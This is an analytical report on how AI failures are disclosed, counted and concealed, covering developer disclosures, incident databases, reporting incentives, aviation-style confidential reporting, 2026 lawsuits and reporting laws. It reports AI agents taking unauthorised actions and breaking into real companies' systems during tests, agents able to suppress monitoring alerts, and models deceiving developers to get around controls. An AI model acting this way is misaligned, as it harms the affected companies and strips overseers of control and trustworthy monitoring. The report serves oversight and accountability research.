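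Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

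### Developers that disclose nothing

Anthropic disclosed no incidents of this kind until late July 2026. All four had already happened, but Anthropic had not disclosed them because it had not yet looked for them. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, may not have searched its logs, or may have found some and kept them private.

How far silence should reassure an overseer depends on how likely a developer would be to find and disclose an incident. Call that probability *d*, and let *p* be the probability, before any news, that the developer has had an incident. If developers without incidents publish nothing, then:

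P(incident, given no disclosure) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability of an incident, *p*, is 50% before considering disclosures. If developers find and disclose 90% of incidents, the absence of a disclosure lowers that probability to 9%. If they find and disclose only 20%, it lowers the probability only to 44%, so it is weak evidence that no incident occurred.

The events of 2026 suggest *d* was low, at least before July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents after the victim published, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI. The disclosures also raise *p* for any developer that runs similar tests on similarly capable models. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

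These disclosures aren't enough to estimate other developers' failure rates. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and one internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer with different partners and less persistent models may have had no incidents. The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor way to rank developers. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched more of its logs.

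A developer that finds no incidents can still publish useful evidence by stating how many transcripts it searched, what period they cover and whether the search method detects known incidents. Anthropic's larger search found the company's four known cases again. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

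## Incident databases built from press reports

Retractions, recalls and company disclosures each cover one field, while incident databases try to cover every kind of AI failure. These databases rely mostly on journalists to find cases. People often quote the databases' totals as a measure of how much harm AI does, so it matters how cases get into them.

### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database gives each incident its own number, an idea copied from computer security's shared catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Human editors decide whether a published report describes a new incident or belongs under an existing number (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports attached. By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1618,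 according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary by Atherton (2026), one of the editors.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects stories from the news aggregator Event Registry, groups articles about the same event into one entry, and adds an AI-written summary and an AI-written reason for labelling the event an incident or a hazard. On 3 December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database.

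Much of that difference comes from what each database counts. The OECD includes hazards, which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 17 OECD entries from 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded somebody's warning or advice. One was Elon Musk's opinion that AI could cause human extinction, and another was a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices. The AI Incident Database lists harms that have yet to happen separately from incidents, as "issues".

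The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. This share is a useful check on the raw total, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, because it would also drop if companies launched more products and journalists wrote about them.

The two databases also date entries differently. The OECD's entry on Anthropic's use of pirated books is dated 2 December 2026, although the copying happened years earlier. Its entry on the invented football match in the West Midlands police report is dated more than four months after the AI Incident Database's entry. The OECD's dates seem to follow the news coverage, so the same failure can count towards different years in the two databases.

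### Where one incident ends and another begins

Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of cases that their rules handle badly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued for years because some children went into foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

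A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. The editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which share its cause, its type of harm and the system involved. For now, a single entry can cover very different amounts of harm. Among the entries added in mid-2026, one covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system wrongly banned. Another covers a Florida couple whom scammers asked to pay a vet's bill, using a fake picture of their missing puppy.

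Some harms do not show up in any individual case, for example if a recommendation system slowly reinforces inequality across a society. The AI Incident Database includes such harms, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

A severity score could help separate large harms from small ones, but only if it measures those harms. Abraham and colleagues used an existing rating that put none of the database's 75 self-driving and driver-assistance incidents in the "severe" class, even though they included deaths in a Tesla in 2016 and in a collision with an Uber test car in 2018. The rating came from a national security scheme, so it probably reflected wider political impact more than injuries. More detailed classification takes a lot of work. When the database held over 750 incidents, its two main classification schemes covered 214 and 188 of them.

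### What the editors were looking for

The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. Of the 25 about political manipulation, 14 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of faked videos around an election there prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases. The new entries also include clusters of robotaxi incidents and older chatbot harms. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

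The search in Kosovo improved the database by preserving cases that the international press had mostly ignored. But another country with just as many faked videos, and no editor searching its newspapers, would appear to have hardly any.

The database captures very little elsewhere. The same batch has 19 entries on errors in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. At the time, Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings on invented citations was recording about 400 rulings a quarter. Even if all 19 entries were court cases, the AI Incident Database picked up at most about one in twenty of those rulings.

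At least 47 of the 148 new entries concern events from before 2026. Late additions like these keep changing the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

News articles that cite the numbers do not always repeat these warnings. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited a 50% yearly rise in the database's incidents from 2022 to 2024. Atherton's earlier roundup, published in February 2026, called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and its headline attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, who describe this case, point out that the source was an informal blog post.

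### Testing press reports against official ones

Researchers can rarely check a press-based count, because no complete record exists for most kinds of AI failure. Self-driving cars are an exception, which is why Abraham and colleagues could compare the database's vehicle incidents with California's mandatory collision reports, month by month. Sean McGregor, a member of the team, introduced the database in 2021, so the team had little reason to want it to do poorly.

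The comparison covers 85 months by the paper's count, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation of 0.123 mentioned earlier means that one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. If the 85 months were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.33, and even the upper end would be a weak correlation.

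A regulator may not need exact numbers if press data can show whether a risk is growing or under control. To test this, the team sorted every month of each series into one of six phases. A month with no incidents is "No Evidenced Occurrence". The other five depend on how the month's count compares with the average for that series and whether counts have been rising over three months. For example, a rising count means "Rapid Expansion", and a high but steady one means "Endemic and Unmitigated".

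The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some months would match by luck, and given how often each phase occurred in each series, luck alone would produce 9.7%. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the data achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

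A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the press data got about 6% of the way.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the press data. The database had no vehicle incident in 46 of the months, while the official series had at least one collision every month, so those 46 could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 (a third) matched. If the official series had its usual mix of phases in those months, about 21% would match by chance and kappa would be about 0.15, which is better but still far too low for a regulator to rely on.

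The team also used an algorithm to find turning points, the dates when the typical level of a series changed:

| Turning point | Official collisions | Press-based incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The press data showed only two of the five official turning points, and those two may have matched by chance. The gaps between all six dates are multiples of five months, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. If so, randomly chosen dates would produce at least two matches about 27% of the time.

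A press count of incidents can rise while officially reported collisions fall, as happened with Cruise. After the company stopped operating its cars in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. The press-based series counted somewhat more incidents in the six months after the stoppage than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but the press data did not show the fall in collisions.

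The mismatch arises partly because the press-based series includes incidents outside California and Teslas with a human driver in charge, whereas the official reports cover self-driving cars in California. A press count restricted to those cars might have matched the official reports more closely. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat the database's whole vehicle category as a guide to how safe self-driving cars are.

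### What a human reader recovered

Abraham and colleagues then asked whether people who know the industry could learn more from the same entries. They set aside the Tesla incidents, focused on California, and assumed that companies do not make their cars more dangerous over time, so that the number of incidents mainly depends on miles driven. From the reports, they identified three changes: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival on the roads by June 2022, and Cruise's departure in October 2023.

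According to the team, this reading identified two of the most important official turning points, presumably December 2021 and August 2023. The algorithm had missed both in the press data. The official series used in the comparison does not go back far enough to confirm the first date, in 2016.

Abraham and colleagues conclude in their summary that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". The expert reading is much weaker evidence than the statistical comparison. The readers were the researchers, who had the official data and knew what had happened to Cruise. They set no rule in advance for how close a date had to be, and Cruise's arrival is six months from the nearest official turning point. They also found two of the five official turning points, the same number as the algorithm. A better test would give the entries to several experts who had not seen the official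 figures and ask each to write down dates.

The assumption about safety is also doubtful. Waymo's August 2025 software release caused its cars to start passing stopped school buses, so a fleet can become more dangerous without driving more miles. The team accepts that its reading finds changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how risky each car was.

### Deepfakes, where nothing can confirm the trend

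No official body counts deepfakes, so the team could not repeat the comparison for its second case, which covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. It estimated how many incidents to expect each month from the trend over time, Google searches for "deepfake" and a rough measure of how available the tools were. The team based that measure on the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. It halved the weight of each star every two years.

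Incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022 and on average stayed above it for the remaining 43 months. The raw numbers did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment makes the problem appear to start about a year earlier.

The team reran the analysis with many different settings and always found a change from a low level to a higher one. The main break fell in either September 2021 or February 2022, depending on how quickly the weight given to old stars declined, so the date is less certain than the increase itself. The increase does not establish that deepfakes became more harmful at that time, because journalists might have started to cover more of them. The model uses Google searches to account for public attention, but its estimate of that effect is very uncertain.

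The current trend is even less clear. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period the team identified. After adjustment, the rate was close to the long-run average because the projects had gained so many stars. Either each use of a deepfake tool had become less likely to cause an incident, or stars are a poor measure of use. Under the standard rules, the label for the whole period since March 2022 would be "Endemic and Mitigated". The team chose "Endemic Unmitigated" because it saw no evidence that any outside measure had reduced the risk, so the label is partly a judgement.

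Some of the paper's policy conclusions go further than the data allow. The paper attributes a significant reduction in risk to TikTok's August 2020 rules, based on a comparison of the three months before and after them. The database was then recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so one more or one fewer story could change the result.

### Why vehicle incidents take longer to appear

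The 170-day delay for vehicle incidents is a mean, while the one-day delay for recent deepfakes is a median, so their ratio of 170 overstates the difference. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of about 17 days, and the mean for recent deepfakes was also 17 days. Vehicle incidents therefore took about 10 times as long to reach the press when comparing means, and about 17 times as long when comparing medians.

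The figures also cover different periods. The vehicle figure goes back to 2014, while the deepfake figure excludes the early years, when reports often came several years after the event.

There is probably also a real difference in how quickly the two are reported. A deepfake usually does its harm by spreading, which brings it to the attention of the people it depicts and of fact-checkers. A car that behaves dangerously on an empty street may become news only when somebody sues or a regulator opens an investigation. The AI Incident Database's charts measure reporting lag up to the publication of a report, so they exclude the time its editors take to add an entry.

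The longest delays between an incident and its press coverage matter more for tracking trends than the median delay. Almost 98% of recent deepfake incidents reach the press within four months, so a count of them is nearly complete by then, while a count of vehicle incidents stays incomplete for much longer.

### How the failures in public cases came to light

Press-based entries often leave out who noticed a failure. *Evaluation Blindness* supplied this information from court documents, regulators' files, companies' own accounts and news stories, and found that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of 36 public incidents.

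The share of failures that triggered no alert varied by type. All four infrastructure failures triggered one, because a crashed server produces error messages, but eight of the 13 cases that broke laws or safety rules did not. Cases of this type typically took three days to detect.

The sample is small and consists of severe cases that reached courts, regulators or the press. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would run from about 37% to 68%. A single author labelled the incidents. A second person labelled only the type of failure, for 20 of the incidents, and agreed every time, so nobody has independently checked the 19.

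"No alert" can also mean that no monitoring system was in place. The sample includes the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, where no such system checked what the lawyers filed with the court. It also draws on the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which most people would not call AI. The figure is reasonable evidence that automated monitoring misses many serious failures, but it is too rough to serve as a detection rate for AI systems in general.

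### What the entries record about the response

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examined responses to AI failures in 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. For each entry, a language model listed the responses reported in one news article. It found at least one response in 6,902 entries, and the researchers could classify 6,893 of those entries.

| Response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
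| --- | --- |
| Legal or regulatory action, including lawsuits | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or another financial or market measure | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

An entry can appear in several rows. The shares exclude entries with no recorded response, which make up 5% of entries from the AI Incident Database and 35% of entries from the OECD. The OECD figure is probably higher because many of its entries describe a warning, which leaves nothing to respond to.

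The table shows what journalists could see. They can report a lawsuit as soon as somebody files it, but they have nothing to report when a company quietly retrains its model. The 3–4% figure for denial or avoidance is almost certainly too low, because companies that ignore complaints rarely make the news.

Timing is also a problem because, for the AI Incident Database, the study used the first report linked to each incident, which journalists often write before a court has ruled or a company has finished its investigation. The study also counts a promise, such as a company's announcement that it will improve its chatbot, the same way as a completed action. Later articles would have to show whether the company made the improvement.

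The classifications are fairly rough. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries chose exactly the same set of responses for only 81 of them. In one entry, ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man murdered his children. The model classified the response as a restriction of the system, but the restriction described in the article was Apple's suspension of its news summaries in Britain.

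## Why errors are reported, delayed or kept quiet

Anyone who learns of an AI error stands to gain or lose by making it public. These incentives can keep errors out of the record or delay their appearance in it. They can also make failures look more common, more serious or more clearly AI's fault than they were.

| Party | What reporting brings | What reporting costs | Likely effect on the record |
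| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Seldom more than a better answer | Time, and embarrassment if they relied on the error | Hides errors |
| Author or operator | Milder treatment if the error would have come out anyway | Reputation, penalties, sometimes a job | Hides or delays errors |
| Publisher or hospital | Trust in the long run | Staff time, complaints, lawsuits | Delays errors, hides small ones |
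| Manufacturer or developer | No penalty for concealment, fewer repeat failures | Repairs, lawsuits, a lower share price | Delays errors, hides small ones |
| Outside sleuth | Recognition, occasionally money | Unpaid work, the risk of a ban or legal threat | Reveals errors that are easy to check |
| Journalist | Readers | Little, unless the error is their own outlet's | Inflates striking cases |
| Competitor | A rival's embarrassment | Distrust that may spread to the whole field | Reveals rivals' errors, hides shared ones |

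A hospital that reports a wrong AI result may be documenting that its own doctors acted on it, which could help a patient sue. A publisher has to investigate each complaint, and the resulting notice embarrasses both the publisher and an author it may want to keep. Both face these problems immediately, while the benefits of disclosing the error are spread over many people and years.

### When it pays to admit an error

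An author or operator who knows about an error can admit it or hope that nobody notices. Let *c* be the cost of admitting it, *e* the cost of exposure by someone else, and *q* the probability of exposure. Leaving conscience aside, admission is the cheaper choice when:

*c* < *q* × *e*

In the Lancet audit, publishers had acted on 1.6% of the papers with fabricated references. If an author's chance of exposure is about the same, exposure has to be more than 60 times as harmful to the author as admission before admitting the error is the better choice. Even if notices eventually reach 6% of those papers, exposure has to be about 17 times as harmful. A lawyer is much more likely to be exposed, because an opponent has good reason to check the brief.

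Exposure can have severe consequences. Cruise lost its California permits after omitting the worst part of a crash from its report. But harsher penalties for concealment do little where *q*, the chance of exposure, is close to zero. Audits raise *q*, and lenient treatment of people who come forward lowers *c*, what they lose by disclosing.

### The retraction penalty

The best evidence on the consequences of admitting an error comes from science. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu and colleagues, compared earlier papers by researchers who had a retraction with closely matched papers by other people. After the retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matches. There was no such fall when the researchers had reported the error themselves.

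That suggests *c* is close to zero for a scientist who admits an error. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because scientists report honest mistakes more readily than fraud. Their colleagues may have forgiven them because the mistakes were honest, rather than because they admitted them.

Later studies mostly confirm the penalty but differ on who bears it. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that citations to faculty members' earlier work fell by 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than their less distinguished peers after fraud or misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that eminent coauthors lost few citations after misconduct. Both findings could be true if readers punish a famous scientist who is clearly responsible but blame a junior colleague when responsibility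 is unclear.

*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) compared 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who had none, matching them on gender, discipline, institutional rank, and numbers of papers and collaborators. The authors with a retraction stopped publishing earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online. Those whose retraction came within three years of their first paper were much more likely to stop publishing.

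In this study, 45.9% of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020 stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. The share among all authors with a retraction is smaller, because the 45.9% figure excludes those still publishing.

Authors who carried on after a retraction kept and gained more collaborators than their matches. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, studied 5,972 retracted papers and found little change in collaboration networks. These results are reassuring for an established researcher, but the authors who carry on are a selected group. A doctoral student who finds an invented reference in their first paper has more reason to keep quiet.

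Retractions for misconduct also take longer. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies in which such retractions took 28.4 to 39.6 months, compared with 22.7 to 24.0 months for unintentional mistakes. Authors with more to lose may resist retraction longer, although proving misconduct also takes more work than confirming a mistake.

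### Recalls that come in clusters

A manufacturer can reduce the cost of admitting a defect by choosing when to announce it. *Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A cluster typically formed after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first recall was associated with a stock-market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalty for later recalls in the cluster. The first recall's penalty was also larger when more time had passed since the previous cluster ended.

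A carmaker that knows of a defect therefore has a reason to wait until another company announces a recall. George Ball, who co-wrote the study, told Indiana University's Kelley School of Business that firms are "either consciously or unconsciously" delaying their announcements.

The share prices are good evidence that companies have a motive to delay recalls, but the clusters are weaker evidence that they act on it. Recalls came every 5.6 days on average over the whole period, and about every 4.5 days within a cluster. The comparison is rough because the pace of recalls changed over the decades, but the clusters don't seem much denser than the ordinary flow. The study separated clusters from the ordinary flow using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Even if one recall does make the next more likely, the cause could be innocent, such as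 several carmakers having bought the same faulty part. A long gap between the date a company confirmed a defect and the date it announced the recall would be a clearer sign of delay.

The AI developers' disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how disclosures can cluster without companies deliberately waiting to make them. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which had prompted Anthropic to search its logs. Carmakers may likewise check their own vehicles after a rival's recall.

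Publicly traded makers of AI medical devices had higher odds of a recall than private ones, perhaps because more hospitals use their products. Pressure from investors therefore doesn't always mean fewer recorded recalls.

### Sleuths, journalists and competitors

Outsiders have fewer reasons to hide an error, but they choose which errors to look for. Anyone can check a published reference list or a court brief without permission, but testing a chatbot is riskier. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, points out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit some safety research, which in effect threatens researchers with bans or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies would not punish independent testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited some outside investigators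 in, but this protects only the people invited. Outsiders' findings will therefore over-represent errors in public documents.

Journalists gain most from reporting errors that are surprising, harmful or made by a famous company, so a wrong opening time won't make the news. Press coverage can therefore omit nearly all ordinary errors while making dramatic ones seem more common than they are. Competition does help expose the press's own errors. Rival outlets found nearly half of the newsroom cases on Press Gazette's list in which it is clear who found the error.

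Litigants also have reason to count incidents broadly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, describes "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events at AI companies. Its examples range from unauthorised access to an Australian government health database to an AI agent that got around a paywall on vote counts in Georgia. A reader who remembers only the total will probably imagine thousands of cases like the database access.

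Competitors can harm themselves by exposing an error. A lawyer who finds an invented case in the other side's brief gains immediately, but a scientist who exposes a rival's error may lose citations too. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) followed papers on topics close to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers and found a lasting fall of 5% to 10% in the related papers' citation rate. The fall was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct. AI companies are in a similar position if one company's failure makes customers distrust every chatbot.

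### Blaming AI and hiding its use

An invented reference can look like fraud, carelessness or a software fault, and the person responsible has a stake in which explanation people believe. A researcher suspected of making up a source is better off if people believe a chatbot did it. Memon and colleagues found that authors were more likely to leave publishing around the time of a retraction when the reason was misconduct or plagiarism than when it was a mistake. An author who never checked the references can also blame a chatbot to make carelessness look like bad luck.

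People have a reason to hide AI's role in an error if their employer forbids AI, their client expected human work, or their readers would think less of an AI-assisted column. Deloitte's corrected report for the Australian government, for example, mentioned AI but not its probable role in the faulty citations. The Nebraska lawyer who denied using generative AI may have been telling the truth, but the record would look the same if the denial were false.

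Whether an organisation's records overstate or understate AI errors depends on its rules. An organisation that punishes people for using AI will probably record too few AI errors, while one that punishes dishonesty but forgives software faults may record too many.

California has removed one reason for companies to blame their software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a state law in force since 1 January bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". A company can still give the public that explanation outside court.

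### Why a target of fewer corrections rewards concealment

Managers can make these incentives worse by treating corrections as a measure of quality. Suppose a publisher prints 100 faulty papers a year and corrects 20 of them, and its board asks for half as many corrections. The staff can prevent errors, or they can correct a smaller share of them:

| | Faulty papers | Share corrected | Corrections | Faulty papers left uncorrected |
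| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the target | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Better checks before publication | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Fewer complaints accepted | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Better checks and rejecting complaints both meet the target, but better checks cost money and rejecting complaints saves it. The target therefore encourages rejecting complaints, which leaves more faulty papers uncorrected.

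Publishers' policies already differ too much for a target of few retractions to be meaningful. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, about 80 times as high. Hindawi had a serious problem with paper mills, but it also retracted the affected papers in bulk. If it had left them in print, it would have come much closer to meeting the target.

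ACM, a professional society for computing, shows how much a publisher's retractions can depend on its threshold for retracting papers. It has retracted 5.65 papers per 10,000, which is unremarkable, but 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident. ACM didn't give misconduct, plagiarism or problems with data as a reason for any of them. It describes its threshold as "extremely high", and it keeps some removed works in a "dark archive" that the public can't see. Oppenlaender's figures don't establish that ACM's papers contain more undisclosed errors than other publishers' papers, but ACM's retraction rate can't rule that out.

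The same applies to AI developers. A target of fewer incidents would have discouraged Anthropic from rechecking its logs, where it found a fourth incident. A target of more corrections would also fail, because a publisher could meet it by issuing notices about spelling mistakes. An audit of a random sample is harder to manipulate because it counts errors whether or not anyone has admitted them.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

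American aviation makes admitting a mistake less risky by keeping the reports away from the regulator that punishes people. Pilots and other staff can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations if the person reports within 10 days. The waiver excludes criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders, according to a comparison by TinyFish, a software company.

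The waiver lowers *c* in the inequality above, so reporting a mistake can be worthwhile even when exposure is unlikely. It can bring in reports of near misses that no outsider would have noticed. Its effect on accidents is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

The waiver also affects which events people report. Pilots gain protection by reporting only if they may have broken a rule, so possible violations are probably over-represented. Two crew members may each report the same event to protect themselves. NASA cautions that the reports are voluntary and not a random sample, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is.

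Copying aviation's ASRS for AI would be difficult. TinyFish compares it with SAFE, a coalition's proposed scheme for sharing reports about AI, which was still a draft for comment in August 2026. Under SAFE, reports would go to the coalition rather than an independent body, and companies that disclosed a failure would get no formal legal protection. Anonymity would also be weaker than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake. Only a handful of companies run the most advanced AI models, so the details of an incident may identify the company.

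*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that the designers of such a system have to decide on, including its policy goal. Confidential reports can help engineers prevent the next failure, but the public can't use them to hold a particular company to account.

### Lawsuits after the 2026 disclosures

A company that investigates its own failure also creates evidence that can be used against it. According to a commentary on the AI Incident Database website, plaintiffs' lawyers can obtain a company's written records of harm. The companies best placed to understand AI failures therefore have the most reason not to document them. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

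OpenAI's experience in late 2026 shows how quickly lawsuits can follow. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unintended ways, and six reports. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity linked to its models. A legal nonprofit had already sued it under California's computer crime law, a claim OpenAI called "completely without merit".

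In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and his office issued a subpoena at the end of the month. Bonta sued on 16 November. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

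The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the conduct at issue, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

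A developer might understandably conclude that candour had been a mistake. Both companies had published detailed accounts of their incidents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had done neither piece of work would have given Bonta less to quote. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and described OpenAI's response to the intrusion as "extensive and transparent".

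The argument against granting immunity for disclosure is that a company could then take any risk with other people's systems and escape liability by publishing a report afterwards. Hugging Face had also announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident itself secret. Aviation's waiver, which exists to encourage candour, excludes accidents and repeat offenders. An intrusion by hundreds of agents into another company's systems would be unlikely to qualify for it.

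Silence didn't guarantee safety from lawsuits either. The nonprofits' complaint of 12 November names Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

California also accuses OpenAI of concealment. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew about. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the complaint also says OpenAI continues to "stonewall" and has answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

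These are allegations, and the figures of 80 and 27 may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the allegations are true, the case is a poor example of a company being punished for candour, because part of the complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little. But OpenAI itself disclosed the 80 incidents in its answers to investigators, so other companies' lawyers may still conclude that it is safer not to keep such a list.

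The remedies will affect future disclosures more than the filing of the suit will. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged conduct. To encourage candour without granting immunity, a court or regulator could impose smaller penalties for failures a company promptly disclosed than for those it kept quiet.

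Some of the other states suing OpenAI have asked for an order requiring it to disclose incidents, according to Vinyas. The Institute for Law & AI defends mandatory reporting because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. A duty to report would leave a company less room to weigh the harm of admitting a failure against the chance of exposure, provided that someone could find out if it didn't comply.

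## Laws that require AI failures to be reported

Makers of medical devices and self-driving cars have had to report some failures for years. Four newer reporting duties cover AI in general: two under the EU's AI Act, one in California and one in New York. By December 2026 only the Californian duty and one of the European ones had any practical effect, and neither covers everyday errors such as invented references.

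### The four duties compared

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, set credit scores or help police assess evidence. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any serious incident, including a death, serious harm to a person's health or a breach of the law on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as it stood in July 2026.

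The Act also requires serious incident reports from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models behind chatbots and agents. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, which are listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

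- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but allows much less time for reporting. The New York deadlines below come from PolicyRisk and the penalties from BillTrack50, two services that track legislation.

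| | EU, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from awareness | 15 days | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that it happened |
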